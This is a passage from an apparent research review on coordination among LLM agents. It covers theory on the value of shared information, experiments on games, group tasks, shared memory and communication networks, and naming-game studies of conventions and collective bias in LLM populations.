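The proof is short. Let Π be the set of joint plans a team can follow, and Π⁺ the set it can follow when its members also receive some extra observation or message. Every plan in Π has a counterpart in Π⁺ that ignores the addition and scores the same. If J(π) is the average score of plan π, then

max J(π) over Π⁺ ≥ max J(π) over Π

because adding options can't lower a maximum.

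Messages also have an upper limit. If agents can share everything they observe, at no cost and without delay, the team can do as well as one agent that sees all the observations and makes all the moves. The best achievable scores therefore line up:

no messages ≤ some messages ≤ free and unlimited messages = one fully informed agent

In the two-bit game described earlier, the ends of this chain are 0.5 and 1.

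The theorem assumes that the agents share one reward, that sending messages carries no penalty and that the team picks the best plan available. LLM agents often don't pick the best plan, so if they scored lower with more information, it would mean that they used the information badly or that it carried a hidden penalty. A gain of zero is consistent with the theorem, since the extra information may be useless.

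### Copies of one model without messages

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents coordinate when they can't communicate. Two copies of a model played one round of a game with 2 to 10 actions. The researchers showed each copy the payoff table, told it that its partner ran the same model, and instructed it to maximise its own reward. They rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

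The baseline is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A pair that matches the baseline scores 0, the best joint outcome scores 1, and the worst scores −1. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. The eleven open-weight models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, mostly beat the baseline when both players had to choose the same action. When the players had to choose different actions, several did much worse than the baseline, including Gemma 3 12B, which scored below −0.5.

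Copies of one model have difficulty choosing different actions. Suppose each member of a pair chooses one of two actions, and the pair earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 otherwise. If each copy independently picks the first action with probability p, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 0.5, when p is 0.5, which is also the mixed equilibrium. At p = 0.9 it is only 0.18, a score of −0.64 on a scale where the equilibrium payoff is 0 and the maximum payoff is 1. Copies that follow the same rule can't score above 0 in this game, and their score falls as p moves away from 0.5.

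Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that the agents had nothing to break the tie with. This is doubtful, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games. Its copies must have treated the two positions differently, perhaps by using the order of the players in the payoff table. The smaller models may have had the same cue but failed to use it.

The study also can't show how much the agents gained from knowing that their partner was a copy, because it has no condition without that information. In Cat & Dog, the same information often made play worse.

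In games between two teams of two or three agents, most open-weight models scored below the baseline in several types of game with two actions and in almost all types with three. Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether the strongest models would also do badly in teams.

### Feedback that some groups cannot use

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) tested the effect of extra information more directly in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*. Between 2 and 17 players each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players can't see each other's numbers or send messages. After each round, they learn either whether the total is too high or too low, or exactly how far off it is. The group has up to 15 rounds to find the target.

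The exact error includes the direction, so it can't slow down an optimal group. Data from an earlier experiment with people show that it is also useful in practice. The table gives the average number of rounds with directional feedback and then with exact feedback, for models that reasoned step by step before answering:

| Players | 2–3 in a group | 4–7 in a group | 10–17 in a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
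| People | 9.3 → 4.3 | 10.8 → 8.7 | 12.9 → 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 6.7 → 5.0 | 10.5 → 8.4 | 12.6 → 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 → 5.4 | 7.6 → 8.1 | 13.7 → 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1 → 9.0 | 11.6 → 13.7 | 14.6 → 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.2 → 10.3 | 10.0 → 14.6 | 14.1 → 14.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus benefited from the exact error at every group size, as the theory suggests. Gemini and Llama got slower at every group size. Many differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but Llama's slowdowns in small and medium groups are large. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

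Maini and colleagues attribute the failures partly to overreaction. For every unit of error, human groups moved their total by about 0.77 in the right direction, and LLM groups moved theirs by about 1.39. Starting 100 away from the target, a group that always reacted like the average human group would be 23 away after one round and within 1 after four. One that always reacted like the average LLM group would overshoot by 39, then be 15 away on the original side, and be within 1 after five rounds. Overreaction of this average size therefore can't explain why so many LLM groups used up all 15 rounds.

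The last few units are probably harder. If ten players are 1 short, exactly one of them should add 1. If all ten do, the total is 9 too high. The best common rule is for each player to add 1 with a probability of one in ten, and even then exactly one player adds 1 in only 39% of cases. Copies face the same tie-breaking problem when they have to choose different actions.

In the largest groups, 19% of the human players kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, which made the task easier because fewer people had to coordinate. No player in any of the LLM groups did this.

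### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, varied three kinds of information about a partner separately. Two LLM agents, one playing a robot and the other a person, did household jobs in a simulated home, such as moving plates to the kitchen. Both knew the layout of the rooms but had to find the objects. Each saw only what was in its own field of view, and they could not talk. The researchers switched three features on or off independently, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions:

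- *Partner's state.* When the agents are in the same room, each learns what the other is doing, such as walking or picking up an apple. It also learns which objects the other currently sees.
- *Object knowledge.* When the agents are in the same room, their records of where objects are merge immediately and without errors. The merged record doesn't show which agent supplied an entry.
- *Prediction.* An agent has to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

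Sharing object knowledge takes no time or effort, and no agent has to write or interpret a sentence, so it is very close to the kind of message the theory assumes. If sharing lowers a team's score, the cause must be how the agents use the information.

Each of four models played all 1,000 tasks in every condition. Without prediction, the success rates in per cent, with the average number of simulation steps in brackets, were:

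| Model | Neither | Object knowledge | Partner's state | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 (4,214) | 54.3 (4,914) | 58.8 (4,022) | 62.3 (3,781) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 (3,056) | 76.9 (3,041) | 76.2 (3,425) | 77.5 (3,095) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 (4,118) | 79.9 (3,081) | 81.2 (3,193) | 81.1 (2,911) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 (3,857) | 82.2 (2,951) | 83.6 (3,112) | 82.4 (2,794) |

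For Gemini and DeepSeek, object knowledge and seeing the partner's state each made the team much faster but hardly changed how often it succeeded. Seeing the partner's state also reduced unnecessary moving of objects, from 44% to 33% of actions for Gemini and from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek. Object knowledge saved far fewer steps when the agents could already see each other's state, 318 instead of 906 for DeepSeek and 282 instead of 1,037 for Gemini.

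Llama 8B's results conflict most clearly with the theoretical ideal. Object knowledge alone lowered its success rate by 6.6 points, but adding object knowledge when the agents could already see each other's state raised it by 3.5 points. These effects differ by 10.1 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model cannot infer why its record of the house has suddenly changed unless it sees its partner at work, but they did not test this. An obvious test would be to label each new entry in the record with its source.

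Averaging each feature's effect over all settings of the other two gives the following changes in success, in percentage points, and in the number of steps:

| Model | Partner's state | Object knowledge | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1, 10% fewer steps | −0.3, 1% more | −2.8, 4% fewer |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.3, 4% fewer | +0.4, 8% fewer | −4.1, no change |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +2.0, 15% fewer | −0.3, 17% fewer | −3.3, 7% more |
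| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.3, 19% fewer | +0.2, 17% fewer | −5.3, 35% more |

The standard error of each change in success is about one point, so each gain from seeing the partner's state is fairly weak evidence on its own. The losses from prediction are much clearer. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each condition only once and give no margin of error for the steps.

Predicting the partner's actions lowered success in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information. The exception was Llama 8B with object knowledge alone, where the gain of 1.9 points is within the margin of error. A prediction adds nothing to what an agent knows about the house, and an ideal agent could ignore it. These agents apparently acted on their predictions, which were usually wrong. Excluding the action already under way, even the best model predicted the right type of action only about 35% of the time. An agent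 that wrongly expects its partner to do a job may leave it undone. DeepSeek's losses fit this explanation, since they shrank from 7.1 points with no information about the partner to 2.4 points with both kinds. The prediction prompt was also longer and described the partner's possible actions, so predicting may not be the only cause of the losses.

As a control, the two Llama models also played with full knowledge of every object at all times. Their teams finished in 43% fewer steps, but the 70B model succeeded no more often than before. Most of the unnecessary work remained, about 94% of it for the 8B model and 86% for the 70B. Prediction still lowered success, though by at most 1.6 points for the larger model. Missing information about objects therefore explains much of the wasted time but little of the duplicated work.

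Information affects speed more than success partly because of how the jobs are divided. Only the agent playing the person could clean, fill or switch things on, and it often had to do this after the robot had moved them. The person agent usually kept working after the robot had finished, and shared information mainly shortened this final period.

### When each agent holds half the problem

The agents in the household could not talk. Agents that can talk freely can be tested more strictly, because in theory a team whose members each have part of the information should be able to match one agent that has all of it.

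Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, ran this comparison with 32 models and mazes of 6 × 6 cells. Each model first solved mazes alone with the complete map. It then worked alone with two partial maps, each missing about half the cells, that together showed the whole maze. Finally, two copies of the model received one partial map each and had up to 50 turns of conversation, in any format, to agree on a route. Either agent could have reconstructed the whole maze from a single message listing the cells its partner could see.

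The score is the share of the route completed. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the pair's last valid position is 2 steps from the goal, the score is 0.75. About half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two partial maps. Almost every model did worse again when it worked with a copy of itself. The losses were especially large for small models, such as GPT-5 nano, that developers had trained to imitate larger ones.

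In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the information got lost because one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Neither agent noticed, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order. When the second agent reported a wall at (1, 2), the first gave up a correct move, even though its own map showed that cell as open.

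The comparison is not perfectly matched, because a model working alone could review its answer, while a pair had to agree on every move. Davidson and colleagues doubt that running out of turns or context explains the gap. They also found that the results depended heavily on which agent began the conversation, and that letting a stronger model handle the opening turns before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap. This suggests that pairs often go wrong early, while they are still settling how to describe the maze.

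Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, separated the effect of having information from the effect of discussing it. In one of their tasks, a leader and two workers assign ten jobs among themselves. Each agent knows its own resources and some of the team's, and the leader makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues compared this team with a single agent that had all the information and one attempt, and with a team that had all the information and could also discuss it. The scores are percentages of the best possible reward, for agents without mathematical tools:

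| Model | Divided information, with discussion | Full information, one agent | Full information, with discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Giving a team full information raised the scores of all four models, as the theory implies. GPT-4.1-mini's gain was too small to be certain, but it was 28 points when the model had mathematical tools.

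In the middle column, two of the models did no better as a single, fully informed agent than as a team with divided information, which seems to contradict the theory. With tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 as a team and only 44.8 alone, a gap too large to be chance. But the single agent had one attempt, while the team had up to six rounds to notice mistakes. When the team also had full information, it did better than the single agent for every model. Discussion can evidently improve an answer by giving agents more chances to check it, and this can outweigh the information they lose by having to talk.

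On other tasks, the losses from talking were far larger. When two agents had to plan a menu from numerical data about ingredients and guests, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 94.6 as a single agent to 12.1 as a team, while GPT-5.1's fell only from 96.7 to 95.6. But when some of the data were descriptions in ordinary language, GPT-5.1 fell from 90.7 to 56.0, and only 60% of its teams' decisions were valid. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so all these figures may understate what the models can do.

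Agents can also ignore good information. In the job-assignment task, one tool calculated the best plan from an agent's beliefs about the situation. The plans it gave GPT-5.1's teams would have earned 96.7% of the maximum, but the teams never adopted one exactly and earned 76.1%. An optimal agent would reject such a plan only if it had a better one.

### Telling agents that they cannot see everything

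Information about the communication network can also affect a group. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a stag hunt in which four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each earns 10. Otherwise the stag hunters earn nothing and the hare hunters earn 3. Before choosing, each player sends the group a single word. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which this one word raised cooperation among LLM agents from 0% to 96.7%.

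They then limited who saw which words. In a ring, each agent saw the words of two neighbours. In a star, one agent saw everything and the others saw only that agent's word. Some groups received prompts that explained the restriction, and others received the same filtered messages without any explanation. All four agents chose the stag in the following percentages of rounds:

| Prompt | All messages visible | Ring | Star |
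| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains who sees what | 70 ± 15 | 5 ± 5 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention it | 100 | 100 | 80 ± 13 |

Hiding messages did little harm when agents didn't know about it. El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents become suspicious once they know some players' messages are hidden from them.

Such caution can be rational. Choosing the stag earns 10q on average, where q is the probability that the other three players all choose it, while choosing the hare always earns 3. The stag is the better choice only if q is above 0.3, so if the other three decide independently, each must choose it with a probability of at least 67%. A small doubt about each unseen player can therefore be enough to change the decision. The theorem about teams doesn't strictly apply, because the players don't share one reward and were told to maximise their own scores, but true information still left every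 member of the group worse off.

The wording of the prompts makes the cause uncertain. The prompts that explained the restriction also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. That question alone could have made agents cautious. The other prompts also left out the number of players and the past actions of unseen players. The number of players may matter by itself. In a separate baseline, agents saw every message and knew there were four players, and all four chose the stag in 77% of rounds. The groups that reached 100% differed from that baseline mainly in not being told the number of players. A better test would add only the sentence about visibility.

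The main groups consisted of Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. Groups in which GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced some of these models also cooperated almost every time in the unexplained ring. Each condition had only 20 games, but the difference between 5% and 100% is far too large to be due to chance.

### A shared store that nobody mentions

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared store in which each could save a value under a name, list the names and read the values. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace. The researchers did not tell the agents that they could use it to communicate, or even that other agents existed.

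Two of the agents each needed a value that only the other could compute. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, which is 34, and then report C_A times C_B. Only the other agent had the number needed to compute C_A, which was 39. If each saved its value to the shared store and looked up the other's, both could report the product, 1,326. The other two agents had ordinary arithmetic problems that they could solve alone. An optimal team would always succeed with the shared store and could only guess without it.

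Abrahamsson and colleagues designed the study as a replication from the start. A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the software from a written protocol without seeing the original code or results, then ran the experiment with new wording and afterward with the original wording. Before comparing results, the two sides exchanged digital fingerprints of their designs and data, which would reveal any later change. The original lab didn't fully follow this plan. It produced most of its data after its researcher had seen some early results from the new wording, and it locked those data later than planned, though the prompts and settings were already fixed by then.

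The table shows in how many valid runs an agent read an entry that another agent had written:

| Model | Original lab | Rebuilt, original wording | Rebuilt, new wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | no valid runs |
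| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

With the original wording, the pattern across models replicated well. The main exception was GPT-5.4 mini, whose rate was 28 points lower in the rebuilt version. Stronger models did not use the store more than weaker ones. Haiku used it in every valid run, while the larger Sonnet almost never did.

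Reading an entry wasn't always enough for both agents to report the right answer. In the original lab, both did so in 48 of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, but in only 34 of 50 with GPT-5.4 and 15 of 49 with GPT-5 nano.

Some of the gaps in the table come from the software rather than the models. With the new wording, Haiku often wrote a sentence before its command, and the rebuilt program rejected such replies. The original program's rule would have accepted 308 of the 309 replies that the rebuilt program rejected. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 runs with the original wording because it put several commands into one reply, which it never did in the original lab. These runs are not evidence that the agents failed to coordinate, because the fault was in the code around them.

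A follow-up experiment, which both sides fixed in advance and ran in the planned order, explains why the models differed. These are the runs in which both GPT-6 Astra agents gave the right answer, out of 50:

| Condition | Original lab | Rebuilt version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared store, with a reminder to check it again | 49 | 47 |
| Private stores, with the reminder | 0 | 0 |
| Shared store, without the reminder | 1 | 0 |
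| Shared store that already contains both halves, with the reminder | 50 | 50 |

The reminder was half a sentence: "check your workspace again before submitting". Every agent that needed a partner's value looked at the shared store at the start, when it was still empty, and the partner's half typically appeared one step later. Without the reminder, no Astra agent listed the store's contents again after its partner had written something, and the agents saved their own halves in about half the runs instead of all of them.

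The problem with Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash was instead that they rarely saved anything. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, these two models found and used them in nearly every run.

The agents probably weren't trying to communicate. With the reminder, Astra's agents saved their halves in every run, whether or not other agents could see the store, so they seem to have been making notes for themselves that happened to be useful to others. Researchers call coordination through such traces *stigmergy*, a term first used for termites that build nests by responding to each other's work.

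The task also gave both agents the same names for the missing values, so an agent that needed C_A knew what to look for. This avoided the problem the agents face in Cat & Dog. In the runs with new wording, GPT-5 nano agents often chose their own names, such as "calc" and "temp", and overwrote each other's entries when they picked the same one. In most of the 17 runs counted for GPT-5 nano in the table, an agent went back to its own note and found another agent's number there. GPT-5 nano did not solve the joint task in any of those 50 runs.

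## Models of convention and consensus in large populations

The agents with a shared store coordinated without being told to. In the classic simulations of conventions, a whole population can also settle on one word or one option, even when its members only try to match whoever they happen to meet or have no goal at all.

### The naming game

In the *naming game*, agents have to agree on a name for one object. Each agent keeps a list of names, initially empty. At each step, two randomly chosen agents meet, one as speaker and one as hearer.

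- The speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
- If the hearer doesn't have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

A short run with four agents might go like this:

| Meeting | What happens | Eva | Finn | Gus | Hana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Eva invents "bo" and says it to Finn | bo | bo | – | – |
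| 2 | Gus invents "ki" and says it to Hana | bo | bo | ki | ki |
| 3 | Finn says "bo" to Gus, who adds it | bo | bo | ki, bo | ki |
| 4 | Gus picks "bo" and says it to Eva, who knows it | bo | bo | bo | ki |
| 5 | Eva says "bo" to Hana, who adds it | bo | bo | bo | ki, bo |
| 6 | Hana picks "bo" and says it to Finn, who knows it | bo | bo | bo | bo |

If Gus had picked "ki" in the fourth meeting, Eva would have ended up with both names, and "ki" could still have won.

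The model predicts that meetings between pairs are enough to produce a convention that everyone shares, with each name equally likely to win. It also predicts that a *committed minority*, agents who always use the same name, can overturn an established convention if their share of the population is above some threshold. In theoretical models, the threshold ranges from 10% to 40%, depending on the assumptions, and an experiment with people supports a figure of 25%.

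### Language models in the naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested both predictions, mostly with groups of 24 copies of one model. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt described a 100-round game against one other player, so the agents weren't told that they were part of a larger population or that their partners changed.

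This setup differs from the naming game in that the agents have a record of past meetings instead of a list of names, and no rule for updating it. The groups still behaved much like the simulated ones. Groups of each of the four language models reached a shared convention, at a pace close to the theoretical model's. Three of the models did so within 15 population rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. The team's later work defines a round as a number of meetings equal to the number of agents, which would make 15 rounds about 30 meetings per agent. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also converged in a similar number of rounds.

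Agents in other experiments often failed to agree on a number even when prompted to. The task here is easier because the agents can settle on any letter, nobody is trying to prevent agreement, and each agent only has to match one partner at a time.

The prediction that every name is equally likely to win did not hold. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave agents a choice between Q and M and first checked that a single agent with an empty memory had no significant preference. They then ran 40 groups per model, and also measured how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention:

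| Model | Groups that settled on M / on Q | Committed share needed to overturn M | Committed share needed to overturn Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 / 4 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 / 0 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 / 0 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 14 | 21% | 21% |

They call this *collective bias*, a preference of the group that its members don't show when tested alone. The evidence is overwhelming for the Llama models but weak for Claude. Claude's split was 26 to 14, and 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

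The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent plays M and meets a Q, then switches to Q and meets an M. It returns to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history returns to Q only 45% of the time. This difference doesn't show in an agent's first choice, but by the third meeting 56% of choices are M, and M's lead grows with every further meeting.

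Committed minorities overturned conventions, so the second prediction also broadly holds. But only three of the eight thresholds lie within the 10–40% range that theory predicts. Llama 2 needed a committed majority to overturn M, while Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The figures are also rough, because one agent in a group of 24 is about 4% of the population, and for most models a convention counted as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with shorter memories, and each of their thresholds comes from only three runs.

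### Recall of training data

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that nobody can distinguish such results from data leakage. Language models' training data probably includes material about coordination games, so the models may be reproducing a known outcome. They gave a model the prompt and asked whether it resembled an existing theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. The model identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice, and predicted rapid convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that consensus is trivial if agents keep whichever word last produced a match.

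Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the model was describing two players rather than a population. When they asked several models whether the opponent was one player or a population, every answer was one player. Knowing how a pair converges doesn't explain how a population does, because different pairs start with different words and their members then have to interact with agents they haven't met.

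A simple calculation supports the reply on this point. Suppose agents keep their word after a match and adopt their partner's word after a mismatch. If only two words are in use, matched pairs keep their words and mismatched pairs swap them, so the number of agents using each word never changes and a divided group never reaches consensus. After their first meeting, Llama 3.1 agents follow this rule almost exactly, keeping a successful word 99.4% of the time and switching after a failure 97.3% of the time. Consensus must therefore depend on how they respond to longer histories, which makes it less trivial than Barrie and Törnberg suggest.

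Their questions show that a model can recognise the type of game and knows a sensible strategy for two players, but not that it could know which letter will win, since the game has no correct letter to remember. Recall is also a poor explanation for Llama 3.1 groups that gave up an established convention on their own, because a textbook strategy would be to keep it.

The reply doesn't rule out that the agents' habits in each meeting come from texts about games. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already tried random strings instead of letters and two other styles of prompt, but every version described two players earning points. A stronger test would hide the same structure in ordinary work, such as choosing names for shared files. Whether the simulation results transfer depends less on where the habits come from than on whether the group behaves as the simulation predicts. But their origin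 does affect whether the agents would behave this way in a task that doesn't look like a game.

### Replacing the model with a table of its choices

Querying a language model at every meeting is slow and expensive, since a population of 10,000 agents would make two million choices in 100 rounds. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In their version of the game, an agent's choice depends only on its memory. With two words and five remembered meetings, only 1,365 memories are possible, including the shorter ones early in the game.

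For each memory, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and read the scores it assigned to the two words at the point where its answer would appear. If the scores are w₁ and w₂, the probability of choosing the first word is

P(word 1) = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

where T is the temperature. Equal scores give 50%, and at the temperature of 0.5 used here, a lead of 1 gives 88%. The simulation stores all these probabilities in a table. At each meeting it looks up both agents' memories, draws their words at random with the stored probabilities, and updates the memories.

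The table closely reproduced the model's direct behaviour where Flint and colleagues compared the two. They collected 1,000 written answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 for each of the 64 full memories, using the words "his" and "her" and a memory of three meetings. The probabilities differed significantly from the table's in four cases, and about three such differences would be expected by chance. Whole groups also behaved similarly under both methods in three combinations of model and word pair, but with only 20 to 50 direct runs at each group size, these comparisons could miss moderate differences.

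The method works because memories are short and the prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, so every possible history can be listed. Agents that reason first or exchange free text have far too many possible histories to list. Where listing is feasible, the method produces a simulated agent whose rule is measured from an LLM agent rather than assumed by a theorist.

### Larger groups are more predictable

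Flint and colleagues built tables for four models and eleven word pairs, many of them related to social stereotypes, and varied the size of the population. Larger populations were more likely to settle on the same word in every run. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but such matches mostly cancel out in a large one, so small differences in how agents respond to their memories decide it instead.

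The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B (a model from the Qwen family) with "Black" and "White". Tests with one group size can therefore be misleading. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more collectively preferred "gay".

When every agent in the naming game has the same fixed preference, even a slight one leads the group to the preferred word, so this version of the game can't produce this reversal. Phi-4's results came closest to this version's predictions but still departed strongly from them for five of the eleven word pairs.

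For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the sums count those that arrive. Complete agreement is a possible resting point of this equation if agents that remember only one word always choose that word again. The group stays in agreement only if small deviations die out.

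Llama 3.1 is an exception to the prediction that a convention always emerges. Large Llama populations remained mixed between "less" and "more", and between "old" and "young". In the equation, small deviations from a consensus on either "less" or "more" grow, so the population does not settle on either word. The classical naming game has no such mixed state.

### Who meets whom

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) applied the same tables of choices to fixed networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where only neighbours could meet. They compared a fully connected population with three sparser kinds of network. In one, every agent had four neighbours, and in another, a few hubs had many more neighbours than the rest.

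For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, the fully connected population was fastest and the network with four neighbours slowest. QwQ took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long with four neighbours as in the fully connected population, depending on the words, but at most 1.8 times as long with 16. Llama didn't follow this order for most word pairs, and for three of them the order was reversed.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" when fully connected, but on "he" in 95% of runs when each agent had four neighbours.

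Sparse networks also helped in a case where the fully connected population failed to reach consensus. Llama agents always agreed on "young" or "old" when each had four fixed neighbours, but never when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting. Repeated contact with the same few partners apparently lets local agreements form and spread. Such contact didn't help much with "more" and "less", which stayed mixed in all the larger populations.

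The sparse networks also made most conventions easier to overturn. The next table shows the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn a convention in populations of 10,000, when fully connected and with four neighbours per agent. The *strong* word is the one a fully connected population tends to settle on by itself.

| Model | To overturn the strong word | To overturn the weak word |
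| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% → 12.2% | 10.2% → 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% → 12.8% | 26.2% → 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% → 42.2% | 23.0% → 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% → 30.7% | 0.2% → 0.3% |

Llama's strong words were harder to overturn on the sparse network, and QwQ's showed no clear trend. The medians leave out Llama conventions that collapsed without any committed agents. These thresholds aren't directly comparable with those from the groups of 24, partly because these simulations could run for up to 100,000 rounds.

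The position of the committed agents mattered more than the kind of network. On the network with hubs, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. The threshold was never higher with committed agents at the hubs than with random placement, including in the conditions with Llama. This agrees with the classical models, in which well-connected committed agents are the most effective. It is probably the safest of the network findings to apply to other language models.

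### Following a visible majority

In the naming game, agents learn about the group only through their partners. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), every agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step, one random agent saw a list of all the other agents' current opinions, rather than just a partner's, and chose its own again. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no reward, no instruction to agree and no correct answer to find.

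Let m be the difference between the numbers of agents holding the two opinions, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is roughly

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. With m at 0.2, an agent joins the majority with a probability of 50% if β is 0, 69% if β is 2, and 83% if β is 4.

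Physicists use the same formula in a simple, well-understood model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of all the others. When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so agents who see a lead of m produce an average lead of about βm in their new choices. A small lead therefore grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Unanimity requires a stronger force than a lasting majority does, because even when everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at a time, which is less than one only if β is above (ln N)/2. With β at 2, a group of 20 usually has no dissenters, while a group of 1,000 has about 18. Groups with β between the two thresholds have a lasting majority but practically never reach full agreement.

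For most models, β also got smaller as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the group size at which it falls below the level needed for unanimity:

| Model | Estimated limit |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

*Science Advances* published the work in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. ScienceAlert, a science news site, gives the same limits as the preprint. Its article also quotes De Marzo as saying that every model tested obeys the same law, but the preprint reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo fits the formula poorly and to some extent goes against the majority when the lead is small.

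The comparison with humans in the title is weaker than the rest of the work because it uses Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, and maintaining relationships is a different task from copying one of two labels. De Marzo and colleagues also report that the limit grows exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit is well above the value expected from its score, but they left it out of the fit because they had only a lower bound for it.

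### Why size matters in opposite ways

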